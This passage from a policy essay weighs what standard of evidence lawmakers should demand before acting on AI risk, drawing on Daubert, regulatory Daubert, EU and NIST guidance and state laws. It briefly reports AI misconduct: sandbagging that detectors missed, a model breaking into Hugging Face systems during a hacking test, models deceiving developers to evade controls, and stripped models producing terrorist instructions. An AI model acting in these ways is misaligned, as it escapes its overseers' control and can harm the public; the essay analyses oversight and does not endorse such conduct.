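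Another objection is that process rules lead to substantive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. That's a good answer if the information is sound, but a disclosure rule can also produce misleading figures, such as a bare count of incidents.

SB 1047 regulated process by requiring safety plans, and Transformer noted that the bill let companies decide what to commit to. The bill also included a substantive rule, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Lofgren's complaint about missing evidence was a much stronger argument against the ban than against the plans.

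### California's "evidence dilemma"

Newsom's veto message only partly supported the high-bar side, since he also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public. That month he asked three scholars, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to advise the state on what to do instead. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which did not argue for or against any particular bill.

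The report takes its central problem, the "evidence dilemma," from the International AI Safety Report. Lawmakers who act early on thin evidence may write rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

The report therefore counts more than observed harm as evidence. It includes comparisons with earlier technologies, simulations and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a system fail. It notes that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. This is true, but the prediction rests on well-tested physics. Even the physicists who built the first atomic bombs trusted only their simpler design without a full test, and they tested the more complicated one in the New Mexico desert. There is no comparably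 reliable theory of how AI models behave, and the report itself describes the science as immature.

Climate modeling is a more useful precedent because scientists can compare old forecasts with what happened. According to a study that Bommasani and colleagues cite, Exxon's own researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. This is a reason to accept simulations as evidence, and a stronger reason to make companies disclose theirs. Simulations of AI disasters don't yet have a similar track record. Lawmakers can reasonably give them some weight, but less than they would give a climate model that has been right for decades.

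In response to the worry that rules are hard to undo, the report also argues that a failure to act can be just as hard to undo. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and infected 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about the kinds of weaknesses it exploited years earlier. But engineers had designed the network for a small group of users who trusted one another, and that design was difficult to change once businesses and the public depended on it.

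By mid-2025 the two camps agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence." The paper in Science, the California report and Casper and colleagues all call for developers to disclose more about how they manage risk, for outsiders to test models, and for better records of harm after release. The paper in Science and the California report also support legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith, while Casper and colleagues ask only that developers document any such protection they offer.

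They still differ over restrictions. In a 2024 article, Bommasani asked for strong evidence before any highly committal rule, while Casper and colleagues would let a legislature restrict a model on weaker evidence in some cases. Transformer and others would narrow this gap by having lawmakers or companies decide in advance which test results should trigger which restrictions.

### The dispute over "regulatory Daubert"

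Lawyers had much the same argument about federal agencies more than 20 years ago. Judges reviewing an agency's rule ask whether the agency considered the relevant data and explained its decision rationally. They don't use the Daubert factors, and they often defer to the agency on science. Miller and Rein (2001), in *Daubert Executive Order*, argued that such deference was incompatible with Daubert's principles.

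Raul and Dwyer (2003), in *Regulatory Daubert*, turned this idea into a detailed proposal. Alan Raul was a partner in the Washington office of a large law firm, and Julie Dwyer was a consultant to the firm. If a court insists on sound science in a lawsuit over one person's injury, they reasoned, it should insist on it when a rule affects the whole country. They wanted judges to ask six questions:

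1. Were the agency's methods reliable and scientifically valid?
2. Was the evidence relevant to the issue?
3. Did the agency disclose its assumptions and uncertainties?
4. Does the evidence support the conclusion?
5. Did the agency consider all the important factors?
6. Is there a rational connection between the facts and the decision?

The law already covered most of the last three questions after State Farm, the airbag case. Raul and Dwyer mainly wanted to change judges' attitude, so that they would examine the science more skeptically before deferring to agencies. They had some reason to want this, because in 1978 a federal appeals court had upheld limits on toxic chemicals called PCBs while remarking that an agency's factual conclusions could stand even if they were not supported by "all the evidence, or even by most of it."

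Two courts had already refused to apply Daubert to agencies. In one case, Sierra Club v. Marita (1995), an environmental group wanted the stricter test applied to the Forest Service's plans. The appeals court declined, though it thought such a test might make agencies document their science better. Industry lawyers became the main supporters of applying Daubert to agencies, but a strict test helps anyone who wants to stop an agency from acting.

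In *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (2003), Wendy Wagner replied that nobody had shown that agencies regularly rely on unsound studies. Her opponents Raul and Dwyer quoted a 1992 expert panel's finding that many people thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adjusted its science to fit its policies. That finding does not show how often the agency did so. Wagner later cited the same panel's report among her sources for the view that the EPA did a satisfactory to good job.

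Her better argument was that a regulation alternates between scientific questions and policy choices. Suppose the EPA is setting a limit for a pollutant in drinking water. It first makes a policy choice about how much risk to tolerate, such as one extra cancer per million people. An experiment can then show what dose gives tumors to half the mice, but not whether to count benign tumors or how to extrapolate from a high dose in mice to a low dose in people. The EPA has to choose an assumption, and a judge who strikes down that choice as bad science may be overruling a policy.

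AI evidence involves the same mixture of fact, judgment and policy. Researchers can count how often a model sends a threatening email in a staged experiment, but they have to judge which emails count as threats and how closely the scenario resembles an office. How much risk the public should accept is a question for elected officials. A Daubert-style test is useful for assessing the count and some of the judgments about method, but not for deciding how much risk to accept.

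The journal issue that carried both articles, *Science in the Regulatory Process* (Law and Contemporary Problems, 2003), also included a reply by Thomas McGarity, another law professor. McGarity worried that judges applying Daubert would critique studies one at a time, whereas regulators weigh them together. Which approach a court takes can decide the case. In Joiner, the Supreme Court let a judge reject expert testimony after finding fault with each study behind it, while the court in the leaded gasoline case relied on many studies that were individually inconclusive.

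In another reply, *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act*, Wagner (2004) argued that Congress wrote many environmental laws in the 1970s because injured people could rarely prove in court which chemical had harmed them, and that a courtroom standard would bring back this problem. She also thought that petitions under the Information Quality Act showed what regulatory Daubert would look like in practice. One petition challenged an old EPA booklet that warned mechanics about asbestos in car brakes. Another, from an advocacy group, asked several agencies to withdraw climate models from their websites. An agency that withdraws a warning takes it away from everyone who might have used it, whereas a judge's decision to exclude a weak study mostly affects one trial.

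Even some admirers of Daubert doubt that it would improve agencies. Bernstein (2015), in *What To Do About Federal Agency Science*, credits the test with improving expert evidence in toxic-substance lawsuits, but sees little reason to think that courts understand science better than agencies do. The EPA employs hundreds of scientists, while a judge may have two or three law clerks. Congress is between the two, with some technical staff but no one whose job is to screen the evidence members see.

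### Judge Posner's remark

Supporters of regulatory Daubert often quote a line by Judge Richard Posner: "'Junk science' has no more place in administrative proceedings than in judicial ones." A Federalist Society article cited it in a discussion of how strictly courts should review the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. The line comes from a case in which Posner thought the screening had been too tough, although it sounds like a demand for tougher screening.

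In *Niam v. Ashcroft* (Posner, 2004), one of the asylum seekers was Peter Blagoev, a musician from an anti-communist family in Bulgaria. His expert, the political scientist Juliet Johnson, was in Prague at the time of the hearing. The immigration judge had been willing to hear her by telephone from New Hampshire, but not from abroad. He also excluded her written statement after the government argued that she had published mainly on Russia. He relied heavily on a State Department report whose anonymous authors nobody could cross-examine.

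Posner wrote that Daubert doesn't strictly apply to agencies but that its "spirit" does. He thought it would be odd for an agency to filter experts more strictly than a court would, and he sent the case back. The decision concerned two individual petitions against deportation, Blagoev's and a Sudanese man's, so it is weak authority for how courts should review rules that apply to everyone. Its lesson for lawmakers is to hold all evidence to the same standard. A committee that dismissed an outside researcher for lack of peer review, and then relied on a company's unreviewed safety report, would repeat the immigration judge's mistake.

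Courts have not adopted regulatory Daubert as a general rule. After the Supreme Court accepted an expert's undisclosed surveys in the 2019 Biestek disability case, a critic in The Regulatory Review complained that the ruling "encourages agencies to rely on junk science." The third question in Raul and Dwyer's proposal would transfer best to a legislature, because a committee can ask witnesses to disclose assumptions and uncertainties without excluding anyone.

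### How likely must the danger be?

S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, turned against the industry's tactics and concluded that demands for scientific proof always lead to delay. He thought the law should rest on what is "reasonable in the circumstance." Casper and colleagues quote him with approval, but the phrase gives lawmakers little guidance. A simple formula makes it more precise.

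Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real. Let *C* be the cost of a needless rule and *M* the cost of a missed danger. If lawmakers act, they risk wasting *C*, and the chance of that is 1 − *p*. If they don't act, they risk losing *M*, and the chance of that is *p*. Acting is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the usual standard of proof in civil courts. Criminal courts require stronger proof because they treat a wrongful conviction as the worse mistake. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and that ratio gives a threshold of about 91 percent.

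| How the two mistakes compare | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| Needless action is 10 times worse | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| A missed danger is 3 times worse | 25% |
| A missed danger is 19 times worse | 5% |
| A missed danger is 99 times worse | 1% |

Much of the disagreement over evidence-based policy is about which row of this table applies. Casado and Lofgren stress the harm a needless law would do, while Casper and colleagues stress the harm of missing a danger, so they could agree on every fact about a model and still want different laws.

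Lawmakers need reliable methods even if they set a low threshold for acting, because they still have to estimate the probability of danger. Suppose they would act on a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous, and experts put the chance at 2 percent before a test flags the model. If the test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones, the chance rises to about 27 percent, well above the threshold. If it instead flags 60 percent of harmless models, the chance rises only to about 3 percent, which is still below the threshold. A lawmaker who doesn't know the test's false-alarm rate therefore can't tell whether the result justifies acting.

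Small errors also matter more when the threshold is low. Overstating a probability by five percentage points seldom changes the result of a civil trial, but when the threshold is 5 percent, the same error can turn a 1 percent risk into grounds for a ban.

The Daubert factors are more useful to lawmakers as questions about weight than as an admissibility rule. Testing and error rates help lawmakers judge how far a demonstration should change their estimate of the danger. An admissibility rule would discard a weak study that might add to the evidence from several others. Courtroom tests can't determine the threshold for acting, because that depends on how lawmakers value what is at stake.

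### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that the rule would prevent all the harm. Suppose a danger would cost $20 billion and a rule costs $1 billion whether or not the danger is real. If the rule would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 5 percent. If it would prevent only a quarter of the harm, it saves $5 billion at most, and the threshold rises to 20 percent. A frightening demonstration is evidence about the danger, but it usually doesn't show whether the proposed law would reduce it.

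The formula also treats the decision as a single choice between acting and doing nothing, but a legislature can require tests this year and decide on restrictions next year, when it knows more. A reporting rule might prevent almost no harm directly and still be worthwhile because of what lawmakers would learn from it. This is the main argument for process regulation.

The numbers may be little better than guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate *p*. If *M* includes human extinction, the threshold falls almost to zero, as it does under the reasoning in the leaded gasoline case. But if AI could cure major diseases, a ban that delayed the cures might lead to millions of deaths, so *C* could be enormous too. Dividing one of these guesses by the other gives a threshold that looks precise but is too uncertain to trust.

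Even when the probability estimates are accurate, a low threshold has a political drawback. If lawmakers acted on 20 unrelated dangers that each had a 5 percent chance of being real, about 19 of their rules would turn out to be needless. That could still be the right policy if the remaining danger were bad enough, but voters would see 19 false alarms and might not listen to the next warning.

The formula also ignores who bears each burden. A rule that burdens a few small developers to protect millions of people could have the same totals as one that protects a single industry and burdens everyone else. Some burdens can't be traded off this way. A ban on models discussing certain subjects might easily satisfy the formula and still violate the First Amendment.

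## What standard could legislatures and agencies apply?

American criminal law requires stronger evidence for more serious actions. A police officer can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but needs probable cause to make an arrest, and a court can't convict without proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Lawmakers could treat AI risk demonstrations similarly, requiring little evidence to open an inquiry and much more to ban a model.

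The four-level standard in the table is a synthesis, and no legislature has adopted one like it for AI. The principle that more committal rules need better evidence comes from the 2024 article led by Rishi Bommasani, and the lighter treatment of disclosure rules comes from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell. The questions about testing, error and review come from the Daubert factors, the comparison with real use from the substantial similarity rule, and the requirements for records from the rules on authentication and chain of custody.

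| Measure | Testing | Error | Review | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | One observed case | No estimate needed | The presenter answers staff questions | The presenter keeps the raw record |
| Requiring disclosure | Repeated runs on identified models | Number of runs, failures and margin of error | A qualified outsider reads the full record | Complete logs, with a hash stored elsewhere |
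| Requiring tests or audits | A comparison group, and a trial of the required test itself | Rough rates of misses and false alarms | An independent team repeats the main result | Enough code and data to rerun the test |
| Restricting or banning a system | Conditions close to real use, or verified incidents | Measured rates, low enough for what is at stake | A team with no stake repeats the work, and a critic attacks it | Original records that opponents can examine |

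The levels describe how well lawmakers should know the size of a danger. They don't specify how likely the danger has to be. Measures are ordered by their actual burden. An audit that delayed every release by two months could be more burdensome than a ban on one minor feature, and would then need better evidence.

One credible observation is enough to start an inquiry, because an inquiry takes some staff time and a few letters, and a committee can drop it if the concern proves unfounded. The presenter should still keep the transcripts, because the committee will need to examine them if it later wants to do more.

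To justify a disclosure rule, a legislature or agency mainly needs to show that somebody holds information the public needs and can't otherwise get. OpenAI's refusal to hand over its logs of the Hugging Face break-in is good evidence of that, whatever the logs contain. The evidence of danger can be rough, but it should include repeated runs, since a rule based on a fluke would make companies collect the wrong information.

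A law that requires a test needs evidence both that the danger is plausible and that the test works. In the 2025 contest over sandbagging, the team trying to detect it could not reliably tell which models were hiding their abilities. If a legislature had required every developer to pass a sandbagging test that year, passing would have reassured people but given little evidence that a model was not hiding its abilities. The legislature would have done better to fund research on the test.

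A restriction also needs evidence that it would reduce the harm. In an emergency, lawmakers could restrict a model on evidence that would normally justify only an audit, provided the restriction expires on a fixed date unless somebody produces better evidence. The same levels should apply to claims of safety. A company that wants a legislature to repeal a ban because its model is harmless should need evidence as strong as the ban's supporters needed.

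### Evidence duties in Europe and in technical guidance

The European Union already asks for most of what the table lists under tests. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary but also a minimum standard of practice.

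Developers that sign the code promise evaluations with three qualities. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. Developers can support it by using large enough samples and keeping test questions out of the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, so developers should document how the test differs from the real world. Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. External validity resembles the substantial similarity rule that courts apply, but it concerns a model's future behavior rather than a past event.

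The European Commission's code also sets a high standard for elicitation. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people who might misuse the model, and they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. It bars developers from storing or analyzing an outside evaluator's test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the questions.

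Elicitation can greatly change a result. A model that solves a problem in 20 percent of independent attempts has about a 67 percent chance of solving it at least once in five tries, and one correct answer is enough for an attacker who can recognize it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers reported about their elicitation with the code's requirements, and noted where a report gave results for five attempts. This kind of comparison can find gaps in what companies publish, but a company may have done more or less than it reported.

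The code has two weaknesses as a standard of evidence. It gives examples of good practice but sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about whether 50 runs are enough. It also requires independent outside evaluators but lets a developer go ahead without them if an early search finds nobody qualified. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty, but initially decides for itself how much it matters.

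American technical guidance is narrower. In January 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the federal standards agency NIST, announced a draft guide on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer can grade. NIST acknowledged that consistent practices for evaluations "are only beginning to emerge." A companion publication the next month, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), offered methods for estimating how a model would do on similar questions outside the benchmark. These methods matter because a model's score on 500 particular questions can look like a more precise measure of the whole subject than it is.

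NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, published its own guide in July. The guide doesn't cover tests of safeguards or how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing AI agents. Lawmakers will find little in it about the evidence they have seen, because the NCITE workshop was about safeguards and the Senate's September hearing was about agents.

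Outsiders can make little use of a good evaluation if the developer describes it badly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, companies and civil society. It mentions a test of laboratory knowledge that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can't compare the score with earlier ones unless they know exactly what changed.

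Some of the checklist's questions would suit a committee hearing as well as a company report:

- What result would have shown that the model lacks the dangerous ability?
- Which version did the testers use, and which safeguards were active?
- How many times did they run the test?
- How did people do on the same questions?
- Did anyone involved disagree about what the results mean?

The first question is especially useful because the presenter must answer it with a result that would count against their own claim. McCaslin and colleagues state that the checklist measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could satisfy it with a thorough report of a poor test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the checklist to find where small changes would help readers most. Those reports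 predate the checklist, so gaps in them aren't violations of it.

### State laws and the White House accord

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on the same template. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, summarizes their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. CalMatters reports that they must also summarize for the state their assessments of risk from using models internally.

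An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach," and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that transparency alone is not enough. The advocacy group is right that publishing a summary doesn't verify it. But SB 53 is a disclosure rule, and the evidence it produces could help a legislature decide later whether to require more.

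None of the three laws sets a standard for how well a company must test, but they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition covers more than the federal law against lying to Congress, because a company could easily mislead people without lying if it published only its most reassuring results.

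The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any risk from information that is available "in a substantially similar form" from a public source other than an AI model. Someone trying to show that a chatbot's bomb instructions create such a risk would therefore have to compare them with what a search would find. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three states exclude publicly available information in this way.

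The other definition concerns critical safety incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. One type is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior," which keeps staged experiments out of the incident reports. Lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion covers a case like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. The other types of incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-in injured nobody.

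Not every collection of incidents separates demonstrations from real harm. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, for example, has an entry for the April NCITE workshop, *US Lawmakers Alarmed by AI Models Generating Terrorist Instructions* (2026). If a lawmaker cited the monitor's number of entries as evidence of real harm, that count would include a demonstration staged for lawmakers.

New York prioritizes speed over detail in incident reports, which need a date, a reason the event qualifies and a short statement of what happened. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's public records law. The European code gives companies between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, but calls for the chain of events and eventually a root cause analysis. From 2028, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish combined figures. It can also require more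 information, so it could ask how heavily people used each model and use the answers to calculate incident rates as well as counts.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work, which is different from checking whether a model is dangerous. A developer could pass the audit by following a weak framework that it wrote itself.

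The earlier engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also addressed the auditor's independence and access. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer couldn't make payment depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. New Jersey's judges thought similar limits gave a defense expert no real access to TrueAllele's code. Such limits matter less when an auditor is reading a company's policies, but an auditor checking a test result would need to run tests as well as read documents.

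The newest promises are the least specific. In the White House accord of September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

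In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says they also agreed to announce a process for controls meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." Such controls would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the published deadlines requires them to report to Congress or the public either, so lawmakers may learn that an audit took place but not what it found.

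| Rule | Evidence it produces | Quality it demands | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Evaluations, outside tests, detailed incident reports | Internal and external validity, reproducibility, strong elicitation | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law |
| NIST draft guidance | Benchmark results | Sound design, running and reporting | Voluntary |
| STREAM | Reports on chemical and biological tests | Enough detail for outsiders to judge the test | Voluntary |
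| California's SB 53 | Frameworks, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | No misleading statements | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | No misleading statements; explained redactions | Binding from 2027 |
| Illinois audit law | Much the same, plus yearly audits | Competent and independent auditors | Audits binding from 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal monitoring, an outside audit, a board review | Minimum internal standards due by January 31, 2027 | Voluntary |

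Of the documents in the table, the voluntary ones give the most detail on the quality of evidence and the binding state laws give the least. A state could narrow this gap with little effort by requiring companies to complete something like the STREAM checklist. New York's new office may already be able to require this by regulation, since the law lets it consider additional reporting requirements.

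### The NCITE demonstration from start to finish

The April workshop showed House members that models without refusals exist and are easy to use. As presented, the demonstration justifies an inquiry. The committee could ask Hugging Face and GitHub how many such models they host, how often people download them and what the sites do about them. It could also ask NCITE for the complete transcripts, and staff could question Sam Hunter and Joel Elson, the researchers who led the session (NCITE, 2026).

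NCITE's demonstration doesn't justify much more by itself, because members saw a handful of answers from unnamed models and nobody reported checking them. To support a disclosure rule, NCITE would have to identify the models to a qualified reviewer, repeat each prompt, and hand over every answer, including the dull and useless ones. This might take a few weeks. Together with Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the results could support a rule requiring large hosting sites to report downloads of stripped models.

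None of the three state laws is likely to produce that information. They apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A stripped model that runs on a laptop will normally be far below the computing threshold, and the person who stripped it may be a hobbyist who falls below the revenue threshold.

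A lawmaker might next want to require developers of downloadable models to test what their models can do once somebody removes the safeguards. The European code already expects companies to test their safeguards against such attacks. To support a similar requirement in the United States, NCITE could run the same prompts through a model with its safeguards, the same model without them, and an ordinary web search. Experts would grade the answers without knowing where each came from. Using one model would rule out differences between products as an explanation for the results, as they might have been in the workshop.

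Suppose the experts decide that the stripped model gave real help beyond a web search on 30 of 200 prompts, or 15 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 11 to 21 percent. NCITE could then check the experts by mixing in answers whose value it already knows. If they credit 90 percent of the helpful answers but also 10 percent of the useless ones, a true rate of only about 6 percent would produce the observed 15 percent. The other credited answers would be useless ones that looked convincing. A separate team would then repeat the comparison before anyone wrote it into law as a required test.

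An afternoon workshop can't supply the evidence needed to justify a ban on sharing stripped models. Lawmakers would need a human uplift trial of a stripped model, with harmless tasks standing in for dangerous ones, and verified cases in which an attacker relied on such a model for something a search wouldn't have provided. They would also need reason to think a ban would work even though people have already downloaded many copies and could share them from other countries. A ban would hinder security research, since some researchers use these models legitimately. It would also probably face a free-speech challenge, where courts examine evidence more strictly.

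The September sessions added audiences and tasks, but more demonstrations of the same kind don't move the case up a level. Even if a hundred staffers each get an alarming answer, that doesn't show whether the answers are right.

### Who would check the evidence?

Committee staff already decide who presents, so they could apply the inquiry level at once. Before any demonstration, they could ask for a short written statement of which models the presenters used, how many prompts they tried, who checked the models' answers and who paid for the work. Staff can see whether the statement leaves out any of these without knowing any chemistry. The weakness of relying on staff is that they work for the committee's chair or its senior minority member, who may want the demonstration to succeed or fail.

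A disclosure form would be harder to ignore if the House required it. Witnesses at hearings already fill out forms about government money, but those forms don't cover closed briefings. Witnesses may also have to take an oath, as they did at a House subcommittee hearing on AI security that Tech Policy Press transcribed, but presenters at private demonstrations usually aren't under oath. The federal false-statements law specifically covers documents that a rule requires people to submit to Congress, so requiring the form would make the penalty for lying apply to closed sessions too, though it wouldn't address honest mistakes.

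To catch mistakes, Congress needs people who can judge the work. It had such people in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995. The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. In 1983 it reviewed the research on lie detectors, which developed from the kind of blood-pressure test that James Frye took. In studies of real criminal cases, the share of truthful people whom examiners judged deceptive ranged from zero to 75 percent. The office found very little evidence for using the machines to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from doing so.

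That review did much of what a Daubert hearing does, but for a law that affected millions of workers. It took no position on whether to pass the law. Critics complained that the office's reports arrived too late for the votes they were meant to inform. A new office could avoid some of these delays by doing short reviews of particular demonstrations as well as long studies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has had a technology assessment team since 2019 and could take on the work sooner than a new office could.

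Executive agencies have more technical capacity than legislatures. NIST's AI center has already tested Chinese models, and Defense One (2026) reported that the agency was starting a voluntary program that tests models on data they haven't seen, which is a good defense against memorized answers. The program begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it can't yet check a claim about terrorism or hacking. An agency that answers to the president may also find it awkward to tell Congress that the president has dismissed a real danger or is worried about one that doesn't exist.

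An adversarial reviewer would play the role of opposing lawyers at a trial. The committee's minority could choose a qualified critic to review the full record in advance and try to refute the result. The plaintiffs in the Minnesota deepfake case did this with Jeff Hancock's citations. Paid critics can also manufacture doubt, as tobacco companies showed, so the committee should ask the reviewer to identify a specific flaw and, where possible, show that fixing it changes the result. The Third Circuit asked something similar of Hunter Anderson's lawyers, but the reviewer would have the access needed to find a flaw.

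These arrangements suit different levels of action. A form and some staff questions are enough for an inquiry. Before lawmakers order companies to run a test, it is worth waiting for a technical office to review the evidence. For a ban, both the office and a hired critic should examine the evidence. An agency that writes AI rules could ask for the same form with every test result submitted in public comments, and explain in its final rule how much weight it gave to results that came without one.

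### Delay, money and dangerous details

Meeting this standard adds little delay to inquiries and disclosure rules, even for a technology that changes every few months. NCITE's April and September sessions were more than four months apart, which is enough time for four evaluations of the 20 business days that the European code suggests. A randomized laboratory trial takes longer, but lawmakers would need one only for the heaviest measures. If a company releases a new model in the meantime, a committee can ask for a quick rerun of the main test instead of starting again.

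A company could also deliberately delay action by refusing access to its model and then complaining that critics lack good evidence. Cen and colleagues would let a court draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds material, and lawmakers can do the same. If a developer has the best evidence about a danger and won't share it, a committee could reasonably accept weaker evidence from outsiders. It would be fair to announce this in advance so that the company can choose whether to share.

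A demanding standard favors those who can pay to meet it. AI companies can afford large trials, while a university group or small nonprofit may not be able to afford even one. Low requirements for opening an inquiry help, because they let a person with one good transcript have it considered. Public funding to repeat important results would help more. Starting in January 2027, the New York and Illinois laws let the states charge large developers for the cost of administering those laws, and a legislature could fund independent tests the same way.

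Money can also influence the auditors. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting than for auditing. A rule against financial interests may not clearly cover consulting work, and even without such work, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. In July, six House members from both parties proposed a bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit security auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Accreditation can keep out unqualified auditors, but having the government assign auditors would better address the incentive to please a client.

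The hardest objection is that good evidence can be dangerous. An attacker who gets bomb instructions from a chatbot doesn't know whether they work, but could learn which ones to trust if experts published a graded list of the answers. NCITE was therefore right to be careful about naming its models in front of a large audience, and demanding that it publish everything would be a mistake.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the tester leave the hazardous details out of the public report but give them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which would add a statement about what it saw. NCITE could publish the number of prompts, the overall rates and the grading method, and let the third party confirm the models' names and the accuracy of the answers. Drafters in the New York State Legislature took a related approach to redactions by requiring a company to describe,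 as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

The need to keep hazardous answers secret doesn't justify keeping test methods secret. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework for the federal government's voluntary reviews of frontier models before release. The government has good reasons to hide the weaknesses it finds in a particular model, but outsiders can't judge a finding that a model is safe without knowing what kind of test the model passed, how many times the government ran the test and what result would have counted as a failure.
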